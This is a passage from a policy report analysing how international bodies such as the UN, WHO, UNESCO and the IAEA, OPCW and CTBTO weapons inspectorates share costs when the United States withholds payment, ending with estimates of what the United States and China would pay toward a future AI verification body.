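| Fewer senior posts | Washington was asking for further cuts in April 2026 |
| Access for American auditors to financial data | No UN body had signed the written agreement that Congress requires by June 2026 |

Most of the demands that the UN has met are ones that a shortage of money would have forced on it anyway. Peacekeeping is the clearest case. Pollard said that the UN had begun to cut spending by 15 percent because of "announced reductions in the payment of assessed contributions". Such a cut does not necessarily mean that the UN has accepted the non-payer's argument, and other members could reverse it if the money came back.

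The effect of late payment on the regular budget is harder to show. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organisations, so Guterres had good reason to expect less American money when he launched UN80, his programme to reform the UN for its eightieth anniversary, in March. But the UN also undertakes reforms every five to ten years, and it says that UN80 was not designed to solve the cash crisis. China's wish for tighter spending gave Guterres another reason to economise. The Assembly then approved about $210 million more than the amount he had requested in October 2025, but nobody can know what it would have approved if the United States had paid.

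Yeo (2026), president of the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American support of the UN, described the smaller budget to Congress as a win for American taxpayers and credited the American mission in New York. He had a reason to praise the result, since Congress may be more willing to pay if it believes it has won. The State Department could not easily confirm the claim, because its inspector general found in January 2026 that the bureau responsible for UN reform had "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" to measure progress.

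The lower budget directly saves the United States only about $59 million a year, and it saves China, which set no conditions, almost as much. Unlike in 2000, the United States has not won a lower rate or ceiling. In 2000, Congress named exact percentages and an exact sum of money, and the Assembly could meet the main demand with a single decision. Under the April 2026 terms, the United States promised only a "significant" payment in return for changes that Guterres could not make alone.

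The September payment does not prove that the two sides had made a deal either. Waltz had said in February that the first payment would be partly in recognition of "some of the reforms that we've seen". The September payment fits that explanation, but it also came when the United States was close to losing its vote in the Assembly and shortly before Trump was expected to speak there. The administration did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for its reasons.

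The 2027 budget will be a better test because it is the first regular budget members have negotiated since the United States set out its terms. The Assembly usually agrees on the budget in the last days of December. By then Guterres will be about to leave office, so his successor will have to deal with the demands on pensions and senior posts.

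## What happened where the largest contributor left or had its share cut?

The United States has stayed in the UN while withholding money, but the second Trump administration has withdrawn from dozens of other international bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service. UNESCO and the World Health Organization (WHO) charged the United States 22 percent of their members' dues, the same rate as the UN. In other organisations, the United States remained a member and negotiated a lower rate.

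| Organisation | What changed | Largest payer before | Largest payer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | The United States stopped paying in 2011 and later left | United States, 22% | China, 19.7% in 2022–2024 |
| World Health Organization | The United States left in January 2026 | United States, 22% | China, 25.6% of the dues from the other members |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | The United States never joined | | China, 22% |
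| Organization of American States | Members lowered the American rate | United States, nearly 60% | United States, just under 50% |
| NATO common budgets | Allies agreed in 2019 to lower the American rate | United States, about 22% | United States and Germany, about 16% each |

### UNESCO

The Obama administration stopped paying UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, after the agency's members admitted Palestine in 2011. American laws from the 1990s barred payments to any UN agency that did so. American dues had made up about a fifth of UNESCO's funding, according to Truthdig's *U.S. Skips Dues, Loses UNESCO Voting Rights*. UNESCO later suspended the American vote. The first Trump administration announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, and it rejoined in 2023 under the Biden administration.

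More than a decade without American money did not reverse the decision to admit Palestine, which has remained a member. The American laws also left little room for a bargain like the one Holbrooke struck in 2000, because officials could not resume payment in exchange for a compromise. Congress had to change the law before the United States could return.

After the United States left, UNESCO divided its whole budget among the remaining members. In 2022–2024, China's rate was 19.704 percent at UNESCO and 15.254 percent at the UN. Canada's rates were 3.395 and 2.628 percent, and Brazil's were 2.600 and 2.013 percent. Each country's UNESCO rate was about 29 percent higher than its UN rate. Removing the American share of 22 percent raises the other members' rates by 28 percent (100 divided by 78), and Israel's departure accounts for most of the remaining difference.

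When the United States left UNESCO, all the other members helped to make up the lost contributions, but China's rate rose by the most percentage points. China became the largest payer and its contribution reached about $65 million, according to Al-Monitor's *How US exit from UNESCO helps China* (2025).

In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO again. It remains a full member until the exit takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). UNESCO says it is better prepared this time because American money is now only 8 percent of its total budget and its other funding has grown, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

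This 8 percent is a share of all UNESCO's income, including voluntary gifts, so it is not comparable with the 22 percent of 2011, which was a share of assessed contributions. The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it* puts the American contribution at $75 million a year, which implies a total income of about $940 million. But $75 million is roughly a quarter of UNESCO's regular budget, which is only about $305 million. UNESCO has become less dependent on the United States overall by raising money elsewhere, but its regular budget still depends on the American contribution as much as it did in 2011.

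UNESCO's members set its budget for 2026 and 2027 at $610 million, but it plans to spend only $534.6 million, according to IOC-UNESCO's *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027*. The difference of $75.4 million is almost exactly one year of American dues, so UNESCO is probably planning to do without the American payment for 2027. Its ocean commission, whose work includes tsunami warning, would get $16.2 million, 23 percent less than in the previous two years. A $31 million surplus from UNESCO's accounts may soften some of the cuts.

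Other members have not offered to make up the whole loss. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* reports that Britain, Argentina and the African group were among those that supported zero growth when the Executive Board debated the budget. If UNESCO again divided the American share among the other members, China's current UN rate of 20.004 percent would translate to a UNESCO rate of about 25.8 percent, unless UNESCO applied a ceiling.

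Commentators expect China to gain influence from the US withdrawal from UNESCO, as Brookings' *As the US steps out of UNESCO, China steps up* (2026) argues. The Biden administration gave the same concern as a reason for rejoining. Rivalry with China helped bring the United States back but did not stop the next administration from leaving, so it does not reliably ensure that either country will keep paying.

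### The World Health Organization

President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would withdraw from WHO. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), a paper for its Executive Board, set out a "78% model" for handling the missing share. WHO would keep the American rate of 22 percent on its scale, expect no money from the United States, and adopt a budget that the other 78 percent could support. The withdrawal would not raise any other member's percentage.

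WHO's members had also agreed in 2022 to raise their dues in steps, with the next increase, of 20 percent, due in 2026. The table shows the combined effect in millions of dollars a year, calculated from the rates and bills in WHO's paper.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All dues, including the American share | 574.1 | 689.0 |
| American share (22%) | 126.3 | 151.6 |
| Dues from all other members | 447.8 | 537.4 |
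| China's dues | 87.6 | 137.8 |
| China's part of the dues from other members | 19.6% | 25.6% |

The other members owe $89.6 million more than in 2025, which replaces about 71 percent of the dues the United States owed that year. China accounts for $50.2 million of the increase, more than all the others together. Of China's increase, $27 million comes from its higher rate on the new UN scale and the rest from the 20 percent rise. Japan's bill grew by only $1.6 million and Germany's by $4.1 million. Brazil's fell by $1.8 million because its rate dropped.

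China would have paid more if WHO had used UNESCO's method and spread the American share over its other members. Its bill would have been about $177 million, or $152 million with a 22 percent ceiling. The 78 percent model spared other governments an increase beyond the one they had already planned, but it left WHO smaller.

### China's resistance to higher dues

China tried to slow the planned fee increase. *WHO Faces China Pushback on Member State Fee Increase* (Anderson, 2025) reports that at the Executive Board in February 2025, China's delegate said members lacked clear information and asked for other options, some as low as 5 percent. Chile and Peru also had reservations, although both supported the long-term plan. Health Policy Watch counted China as one of only two states to oppose the increase in a later debate, while the 47 countries of WHO's African region supported it.

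With the United States gone from WHO, China would provide about a quarter of any general increase in contributions, although its official rate is about a fifth. African countries would pay very little of the increase and stood to lose a great deal if WHO shrank further.

In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, where all members meet, approved the increase in dues without objection. *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (Anderson, 2025) reports that China promised $500 million over five years at the same meeting. It was unclear whether this included the higher dues. *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (The Star, 2026) reports that Pete Baker of the Centre for Global Development, a research institute, thinks the pledge consists mainly of the higher dues. At the 2026 level, the extra dues total about $250 million over five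 years, half of the pledge. Further increases in dues could make up some of the rest.

Seventeen months later, there was still no record that Beijing had paid the $500 million, according to Lin (2026), *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (roughly, "US exit from WHO sets off budget collapse, and Beijing's $500 million may be an empty cheque"). The article, from the Taiwanese site Newtalk, is openly critical of Beijing. But if Baker is right, there may be no separate payment to find, because much of the money would arrive as China's ordinary dues.

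### The money outside the scale

According to Anderson, the United States was due to provide about $900 million to WHO in 2024 and 2025, of which about $260 million was dues. The rest, more than two thirds of the total, was voluntary. The 22 percent ceiling limited WHO's dependence on American dues but not on these voluntary contributions.

China has not replaced the American contribution to WHO. Its voluntary contributions came to $3 million in 2025, according to The Star, and it ranked tenth among WHO's funders that year, behind Germany, Britain and Saudi Arabia. European countries made about 77 percent of the new commitments in WHO's fundraising round before the February 2025 meeting, and China gave $20 million. BusinessWorld reported that at the May assembly Switzerland pledged $40 million, Sweden $13.5 million, Angola $8 million and Qatar $6 million. All of these amounts are much smaller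 than the American contribution.

WHO also has little freedom to move money to fill funding gaps. Voluntary contributions made up 83 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to Think Global Health. Only 8 percent of the voluntary money in its programme budget was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme, and donors chose the purpose of the rest.

WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026 and 2027, which excludes polio and emergency appeals, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The Geneva headquarters lost nearly a quarter of its annual funding. The budgets of the regional offices fell by 14 percent, with the largest dollar cut, $153 million, in Africa. By mid-2026 WHO had lost nearly a quarter of its staff, according to Health Policy Watch. WHO gave up direct scientific leadership of some tuberculosis and newborn-health trials and moved some disease surveillance to Germany.

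Support for WHO's emergency fund also fell by more than 30 percent in 2025. In May 2026, a day before the World Health Assembly opened, WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. Britain told the Executive Board that the emergency programme did not have enough money.

### What the American exit changed at WHO

Trump had long complained that China paid WHO too little for its size and wealth, and cited this as a reason for leaving. China now pays 57 percent more. Part of the increase comes from a higher rate in the scale that the UN General Assembly adopted four weeks before Trump gave notice, and WHO routinely copies that scale. The rest comes from the 2022 plan. China's dues would therefore have risen even if the United States had stayed, and by paying its own dues the United States would have had a vote on how WHO spent the money.

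The exit gave members a stronger reason to carry out the 2022 plan. According to WHO, they intend dues to cover half of the base budget by 2030–2031, up from 16 percent in 2020–2021. Germany's delegate called the latest increase the best vaccination against WHO's "dependency on a very few donors". Unlike a lower ceiling, this remedy replaces voluntary contributions with assessed ones.

Raising dues to half of WHO's base budget would also make WHO rely more on China. Dues for 2026 and 2027 are expected to total about $1.07 billion, a quarter of the base budget, and China's share of them covers less than 7 percent of that budget. With dues at half and the United States still absent, China would pay for about 13 percent, still well below its 20 percent share of the UN regular budget.

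The legal duty to pay dues is only useful if governments respect it. When the United States joined WHO in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country met its obligations for the current financial year. The United States left owing about $260 million for 2024 and 2025, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has seen "no signals" that it will pay. According to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, the Assembly has since suspended the American vote for 2027, but this is unlikely to matter to a government that no longer attends.

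Members will choose a new director-general by May 2027, and China may gain more from that vacancy than from its dues. Lin reports that China has put forward Song Li, a public health official. As recently as June, an article in The Star described another Chinese candidate as unlikely. Candidates' home countries often put money into the race, so the election will show whether China, which has so far paid little beyond what the formula requires, is willing to pay for a leading role.

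A third way to deal with an American absence is for a private foundation to pay. The UN's climate body still lists the United States at 22 percent, and Bloomberg Philanthropies has promised to cover the gap, according to Outlook Business' *UN Climate Body Budget Gets 10% Hike at Bonn Climate Talks*. Like Ted Turner's $34 million in 2000, this keeps other governments' bills down but depends on one donor's continued generosity.

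### A treaty without the United States

The United States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, but never ratified it, so the parties have always had to pay for its secretariat themselves. They use the UN scale, adjusted to their own membership, with the same 22 percent ceiling. In the convention's published table of contributions for 2025 and 2026, China is the country at the ceiling.

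| Step | Calculation | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UN rates of all the states that are parties | Sum | 78.013 |
| Share of the budget for states to pay, after the European Union's 2.5% | 100 − 2.5 | 97.5 |
| China's rate before the ceiling | 20.004 × 97.5 ÷ 78.013 | 25.0 |
| China's rate after the ceiling | | 22.0 |
| Left for the other states | 97.5 − 22 | 75.5 |
| Japan's rate | 6.930 × 1.302 | 9.022 |
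| Germany's rate | 5.692 × 1.302 | 7.411 |

The 1.302 multiplier in the last two rows is the 75.5 points left to pay divided by the other states' combined UN rates of 58.009, with a small adjustment for the cap on the least developed countries.

The ceiling lowers China's share by three percentage points. On the 2026 budget of $15 million, this saves China about $450,000 and raises the other states' bills by about 4 percent. India, for example, pays 1.440 percent instead of about 1.38 percent. At the UN, China and the Group of 77 call for a review of the ceiling because it favours the United States. Under this treaty, the ceiling benefits China, and most of the group's other members pay more as a result.

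China reaches the ceiling under this treaty because the absence of an American contribution raises its percentage, not because it is assessed as any richer than at the UN. The same will happen in any organisation that copies the UN scale and then loses the United States, unless it leaves the American share unfilled, as WHO did.

China and Japan together pay 31 percent, compared with the 42 percent that the United States and China owe at the UN. Most of the difference comes from the absence of the United States, since China and Japan would pay about 34 percent even without a ceiling. The ceiling shifts the other 3 points or so to other members.

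### Rates cut by agreement

The United States used to pay nearly 60 percent of the regular budget of the Organization of American States (OAS). In the OAS Revitalization and Reform Act of 2013, Congress told the State Department to seek a scale of contributions on which no member paid more than half. The members later agreed to lower the US rate in steps to just under 50 percent.

When one country's share falls from 60 percent to 50, the other members' combined share rises from 40 percent to 50, so each pays a quarter more on average for the same budget. The cut from 25 to 22 percent at the UN in 2000 raised the other members' bills by only 4 percent.

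The smaller rate still leaves the organisation dependent on one government, because it could not carry on its normal work after losing either half or 60 percent of its dues. The reform shared the cost more fairly and gave Congress what it wanted, but the American rate would have to fall much further before the other members could hope to fund the organisation alone.

In 2019, after years of American complaints about the cost of the alliance, NATO members agreed to reduce the American share of NATO's common budgets from about 22 percent to about 16. These budgets pay for its headquarters, military commands and some shared facilities. Germany's share rose from just under 15 percent to the same level as the American share, so Germany took on between one and two of the six percentage points, and other allies took on the rest.

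The two largest payers now provide about 33 percent of these budgets, down from 37, in equal shares. On paper this is the best outcome of the five cases, because the largest share fell and no single country took its place. A formula based on income would not have produced equal shares. Germany made a political choice to pay as much as the United States, whose economy is several times larger, to keep it committed to the alliance.

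The common budgets are also a tiny part of what NATO's members spend on defence. The 2019 agreement lowered the American share of those budgets but did not affect the American troops, weapons and intelligence that the allies rely on, so it probably did little to reduce American influence.

### Where the dependence went

The American departures shifted dependence for assessed contributions towards China. At UNESCO and WHO, China's share rose simply because the American share was gone. China had not sought the increase, and at WHO it went against China's stated wishes. The largest single contribution at WHO grew from 22 percent of the dues to more than 25 percent of the dues that members can be expected to pay. A state can therefore provide more than 22 percent of the dues an organisation can expect to receive, even when its official rate is below the ceiling.

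Dependence on the two largest payers fell slightly. At WHO, their combined share of dues fell from 37 percent to about 34.5, because Japan, now second, pays far less than China did in that position. China's growth has not filled the gap left by the American exit.

UNESCO and WHO both survived an American exit by shrinking and finding other donors. The United States has not refused to pay its reduced share at NATO or the Organization of American States, so it is too early to call either new arrangement safer. None of the five cases shows what would happen if China also withheld its contributions.

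With a ceiling of 10 percent, the figure often attributed to Palme, WHO would have lost about $57 million a year in dues at the 2025 level when the United States left, instead of $126 million. It would still have lost roughly $320 million a year in voluntary American money.

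## How do existing weapons inspectorates divide their costs?

Three international bodies check whether states keep agreements on weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to make sure no one diverts material to bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants. The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions.

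All three inspectorates bill their members on a version of the UN scale, so the United States and China are the two largest payers in each. In 2026 all three had to wait for money from at least one of the two countries.

| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on contributions | Statute, Article XIV.D | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII(7) | Test-ban treaty, Article II(9) |
| Assessed budget for 2026 | €439 million | €80 million | $139 million |
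| Limit on the largest payer | 25% base rate | 22% | None in the treaty |
| American rate | 25 to 25.6% (estimate) | 22.000% | 22 to 22.6% (estimate) |
| Chinese rate | 18.3 to 19.4% (estimate) | 20.208% | 20.5 to 20.7% (estimate) |
| Top-two share | about 44% | 42.2% | about 43% |

The IAEA and the CTBTO bill partly in euros and partly in dollars. Their totals here are calculated at one euro to one dollar, the rate used in their own budget documents.

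### Three versions of the UN scale

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to pay according to the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan belong to the UN but not to the OPCW, and the UN rates of the OPCW's members add up to 99.213 percent. To bring the total to 100 percent, the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) sets most members' rates about 1 percent higher than their UN rates.

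The OPCW exempts the United States from the increase in other members' rates and keeps the American rate at exactly 22 percent, although the convention does not mention a ceiling. Without this exemption, the rate would be about 22.17 percent, and the United States would owe about €140,000 more. Its bill for 2026 was €17.6 million, and China's was €16.2 million.

Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has chemical weapons to destroy must pay for the destruction and for the inspectors who verify it, unless the OPCW's executive council decides otherwise. Members share the OPCW's other costs, including inspections of ordinary chemical plants, based on the UN scale of assessments.

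The IAEA's Statute leaves the scale to the General Conference, where all members meet, and tells it to follow the principles the UN uses. But the IAEA did not copy the UN's cut of 2000. In the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), the director general proposed a base rate of 25 percent for the largest payer in 2026, the same as the UN ceiling before 2001. The 21 smallest payers stay at 0.001 percent. To make the total come to 100, the agency multiplies everyone else's UN rate by

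(100 − 25.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22.021) = 0.96196.

The 99.965 is the sum of the UN rates of all the IAEA's members. The 25.021 and 22.021 are the combined rates, at the IAEA and the UN, of the largest payer and the 21 smallest. These are the results for five countries:

| State | UN rate (%) | OPCW rate (%) | IAEA base rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000 | 22.000 | 25.000 |
| China | 20.004 | 20.208 | 19.243 |
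| Japan | 6.930 | 7.001 | 6.666 |
| Germany | 5.692 | 5.750 | 5.475 |
| India | 1.106 | 1.117 | 1.064 |

If the IAEA adopted a 22 percent ceiling, the United States would pay about €13 million a year less. China would have to make up about €3.4 million of that, more than any other member.

The treaty that the CTBTO serves is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have not ratified. Six of the nine, including the United States and China, have signed it (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). In the meantime, a preparatory commission of the 187 signatories runs the monitoring system and bills its members, so both countries already pay for the system.

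The treaty, in nearly the same wording as the Chemical Weapons Convention, bases contributions on the UN scale adjusted for membership. The commission applies the same principle. India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia have not signed, so the signatories' UN rates add up to about 97.5 percent. If every rate rises in proportion to bring the total to 100 percent, the United States pays about 22.6 percent and China about 20.5 percent. If the commission holds the American rate at 22 percent, as the OPCW does, China pays about 20.7 percent.

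### Who pays for nuclear inspections

The IAEA divides its budget into two parts. The safeguards part, which pays for nuclear verification, came to €172.4 million for 2026. The second part, which covers everything else, including nuclear safety and help with medicine and farming, came to €266.6 million. Every member pays its base rate towards the second part.

The agency has long charged poorer members less than their base rate for safeguards, an arrangement it calls shielding. The richer, "unshielded" members, now 32 of them, make up the difference. One argument for this is that a poor country without a reactor receives little from the inspectors directly, while rich countries have the most to lose if nuclear weapons spread. The objection is that poor countries benefit too, because every country is safer when its neighbours cannot build a bomb in secret.

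In 2003 the members agreed to end the relief gradually. They sorted the shielded states into four categories and gave each a different number of years to reach its full rate.

| Group | Year of reaching the full rate | Part of base rate paid for safeguards in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 2012 | 100% |
| Category 2 | 2019 | 100% |
| Category 3 | 2024 | 100% |
| Category 4 | 2032, on a 25-year schedule | 88% |
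| Unshielded | | More than 100% |

A Category 4 state with a base rate of 1 percent owes €2.67 million for the general part of the budget and €1.52 million for safeguards, which is 88 percent of the €1.72 million it would otherwise owe. Its total is €4.18 million instead of €4.39 million, a discount of a little under 5 percent.

The amount this adds to the American bill depends on the size of the economies in Category 4. Suppose Category 4 included China and every other developing country, with about 30 points of the base scale between them, and the unshielded states had 60. The unshielded states would have to cover 12 percent of the 30 points, or 3.6 points, which would raise their safeguards rates by 6 percent. The United States would pay 26.5 percent of the cost of safeguards and about 25.6 percent of the whole budget. This estimate is high because some developing countries are in categories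 that already pay in full.

Shielding costs the United States at most about €2.6 million a year. Paying a base rate of 25 percent instead of a ceiling rate of 22 percent costs it five times as much. If the phase-out stays on schedule, the charge for shielding will end in 2032, leaving the base rate as the only difference.

China would pay about 18.3 percent of the whole budget with a Category 4 discount, or about 19.4 percent as an unshielded state. In either case, the two largest payers would together owe about 44 percent.

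John Carlson and John Tilemann put the figure at 45 percent in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, published in The Korea Times. Tilemann was chief of staff to two IAEA directors general.

### Late payments in 2025 and 2026

Carlson and Tilemann say both countries have increasingly failed to pay the IAEA on time. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the Board of Governors that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. The European Union said in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that it was "deeply concerned". A month earlier, UN managers had said that the UN's own cash would also last only until mid-August.

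The IAEA has about 800 inspectors, who carry out almost 3,000 field verification activities a year. In September inspectors were still working at Iran's Bushehr power plant, but the agency had lost access to other Iranian sites after the bombing of June 2025, for reasons unrelated to money. Carlson and Tilemann write that uncertainty over funding forces the agency to reschedule some planned activities and drop others, but they do not say whether these included inspections.

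The IAEA takes away a member's vote once it is more than two years behind on its contributions. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough to prevent long defaults. The rule does much less to prevent delays, since the United States could owe about €220 million, half of the agency's yearly budget, before it lost its vote.

The OPCW has had to stop work. Dues for 2026 were payable at the start of the year, but about €20 million was still unpaid in late November. On 23 November the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was in a "precarious situation". *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that she told staff by email that the largest payer had not paid its 2026 contribution in full.

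Even if the United States had paid nothing, it would account for only €17.6 million of the missing money, so other members must have owed at least €2.4 million. The OPCW could probably have managed without that €2.4 million.

Dallafior ordered every branch of the secretariat to suspend operations from 1 December while it reviewed its finances and its plans for 2027, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) (roughly, "OPCW head: finances in trouble, some work may stop from 1 December"). Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) ("OPCW head warns of risk that operations will stop from 1 January") also reported a risk that operations would stop from 1 January.

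The destruction of banned munitions in Syria may be among the work that stops. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by 2014, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons. Since Assad fell in December 2024, the new government has been helping to clear up what remains. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that Dallafior visited Damascus in October 2026 to mark the new government's progress, and warns that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

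The American bill at the OPCW is about $19 million, one fortieth of the American bill for the UN regular budget. A cheap inspectorate is evidently no safer from non-payment than an expensive one, but other governments could cover the shortfall much more easily.

The CTBTO's record is better, but it worsened in 2025. At the end of 2024 the organization had collected about 95 percent of that year's dues in dollars and 93 percent of those in euros. A year later both figures were about 84 percent, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Roughly $12.8 million and €9.5 million remained unpaid, and only 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full.

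Together, the United States and China owe about 43 percent of the CTBTO's dues. Only 16 percent of the total was missing, so the two must have paid well over half of what they owed. China was late again in 2026, at least in part. Japan, Germany and France had paid in full by 21 June, but the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) does not list China among the full payers.

The shortfall had not led to obvious cuts by the end of 2025. The CTBTO's staff grew from 312 to 325 during the year, and two thirds of them worked on verification. The number of certified stations rose by one to 293, out of a planned 321, and more than 130 received maintenance or technical support.

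The CTBTO had some protection because its members let it keep $12.4 million of its $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023, mostly to pay for the upkeep of stations.

The CTBTO has put off replacing major equipment by making it last longer than planned, but it warns that it cannot keep using machines past their useful life. Its 2026 budget is also the same in cash terms as its 2025 budget, so inflation reduces what it can buy. A monitoring network can go on like this for years while its stations become less reliable.

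### Paying for one's own inspectors

The UN's reports and resolutions can annoy its largest payers. The largest payers to a weapons inspectorate may also have sites they would prefer inspectors not to visit. A government that withholds money from such a body can weaken checks on itself as well as on others.

How much this matters varies between the three bodies. The OPCW can inspect declared chemical plants in the United States and China, as it can in every other member state. The CTBTO has stations in both countries and certified a new Chinese one in 2025, but it can only monitor from a distance until the treaty is in force and on-site inspections can begin.

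The link between how much a state pays and how much it is inspected is weakest at the IAEA. The United States and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. Most of the money they pay for safeguards goes towards inspecting other countries. Japan and Germany, the next two payers on the scale, must accept inspections of all their nuclear material.

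So far, states' interest in having their rivals inspected has not been enough to protect inspectorates' funding, although it might be expected to make that funding more secure than that of other UN bodies. Stricker (October 2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that two leading nonproliferation agencies were facing American funding limits, even though the State Department had said that they directly advanced national security. The United States also has a strong interest in finding the last of Syria's chemical weapons, but it left its OPCW dues partly or wholly unpaid.

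Delay also does more harm to an inspectorate than to most organisations. The UN can postpone a conference by six months with little harm. But the IAEA's traditional goal is to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon soon afterwards. An inspection six months late may still show that material is missing, but too late for other governments to act.

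A budget shortfall can cause the CTBTO to lose evidence of a nuclear test. Some of its stations monitor the air for radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test. Half of the xenon-133 decays in about five days, so a station that is out of service when the gas passes over cannot collect the same sample after funding is restored. Earthquake sensors might still record the explosion, but detecting xenon is one of the main ways to show that it was nuclear.

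Inspectors also need continuity, because they take time to train and learn what is normal at a site by returning to it. An agency that dismisses staff when money is short loses experience that it cannot replace by hiring new people when the money comes in.

A large payer could also try to buy a finding or choose who runs the inspectorate. Carlson and Tilemann call the late payments to the IAEA "bullying behaviour" and warn that such payments could unduly influence the agency's programmes. But they give no example of a changed finding, and late payment alone does not show that a government wants one.

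A more direct case may be the OPCW's dismissal of its first director-general, José Bustani, in 2002, after a campaign led by the United States. Washington accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons convention, which would have sent inspectors there and complicated the American case for war. Newspapers reported at the time that the United States had threatened to withhold its dues if he stayed.

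If those reports are right, the largest payer used its contribution to help remove the head of an inspectorate. The next year, a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled that the dismissal was unlawful.

Governments can also influence an inspectorate by paying it more than they owe. The IAEA has come to rely on voluntary contributions because its largest payers have held down its regular budget for decades while its work has grown. Governments that consider a programme vital pay for it separately. The United States has long been a major donor, and China has become a significant one. Carlson and Tilemann warn that these contributions can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities.

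## What would the United States and China pay in an AI verification body?

At the start of December 2026, there was no international body to check whether states keep an agreement on AI. Under the UN scale, the United States and China would together owe 42 percent of such a body's cost if every UN member joined, and almost 59 percent if only 13 leading AI states joined and contributions had no ceiling. If the body charged by computing capacity instead, they could owe about 90 percent.

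### Calls for oversight and the first talks

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted it to include independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states also needed common methods for verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A new inspectorate, an existing UN agency or a network of national agencies could do this work.

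In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Neither government has announced a plan for inspections.

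China has also founded an AI organisation of its own. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua reported that it had 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to ratify the agreement. The organisation is meant to promote cooperation and help developing countries, not to carry out inspections.

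### What the proposals say about money

Researchers have written far more about how to detect cheating on AI agreements than about who would pay for the detection. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, from satellite images to inspections of data centres and chip factories. They say nothing about who would pay, and they leave the design of an agency to future work.

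Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes a body modelled on the IAEA to oversee the chips that run AI. He suggests that development banks, agreements between governments or special funds could pay for pilot projects, but he does not discuss members' contributions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list research funding among the unsolved problems and name government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, an American defence research agency, as possible sources. That money would pay for developing the tools rather than for the annual running costs of an inspectorate.

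Some proposals are draft treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states promise to negotiate a verification agency later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers more complete draft language, but accepts that governments might settle many details outside the agreement, as they did with nuclear inspections. Postponing the question of contributions would be risky. The treaties behind all three existing weapons inspectorates include a rule on contributions, so a state knows roughly what it will owe before it joins.

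The proposals give some idea of what would cost money. Wasil and colleagues consider keeping inspectors at some sites permanently. Baker and colleagues describe sensors and network monitors that someone would have to build and install, and separate, secure computers to analyse the results. Other methods, such as satellites and intelligence work, might not appear in the shared budget because governments would pay for their own.

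The examples below assume a budget of $200 million a year, between the budgets of the CTBTO and the IAEA. Each percentage point is then worth $2 million. The real budget could be very different, but the percentages would be the same.

### If every UN member joined

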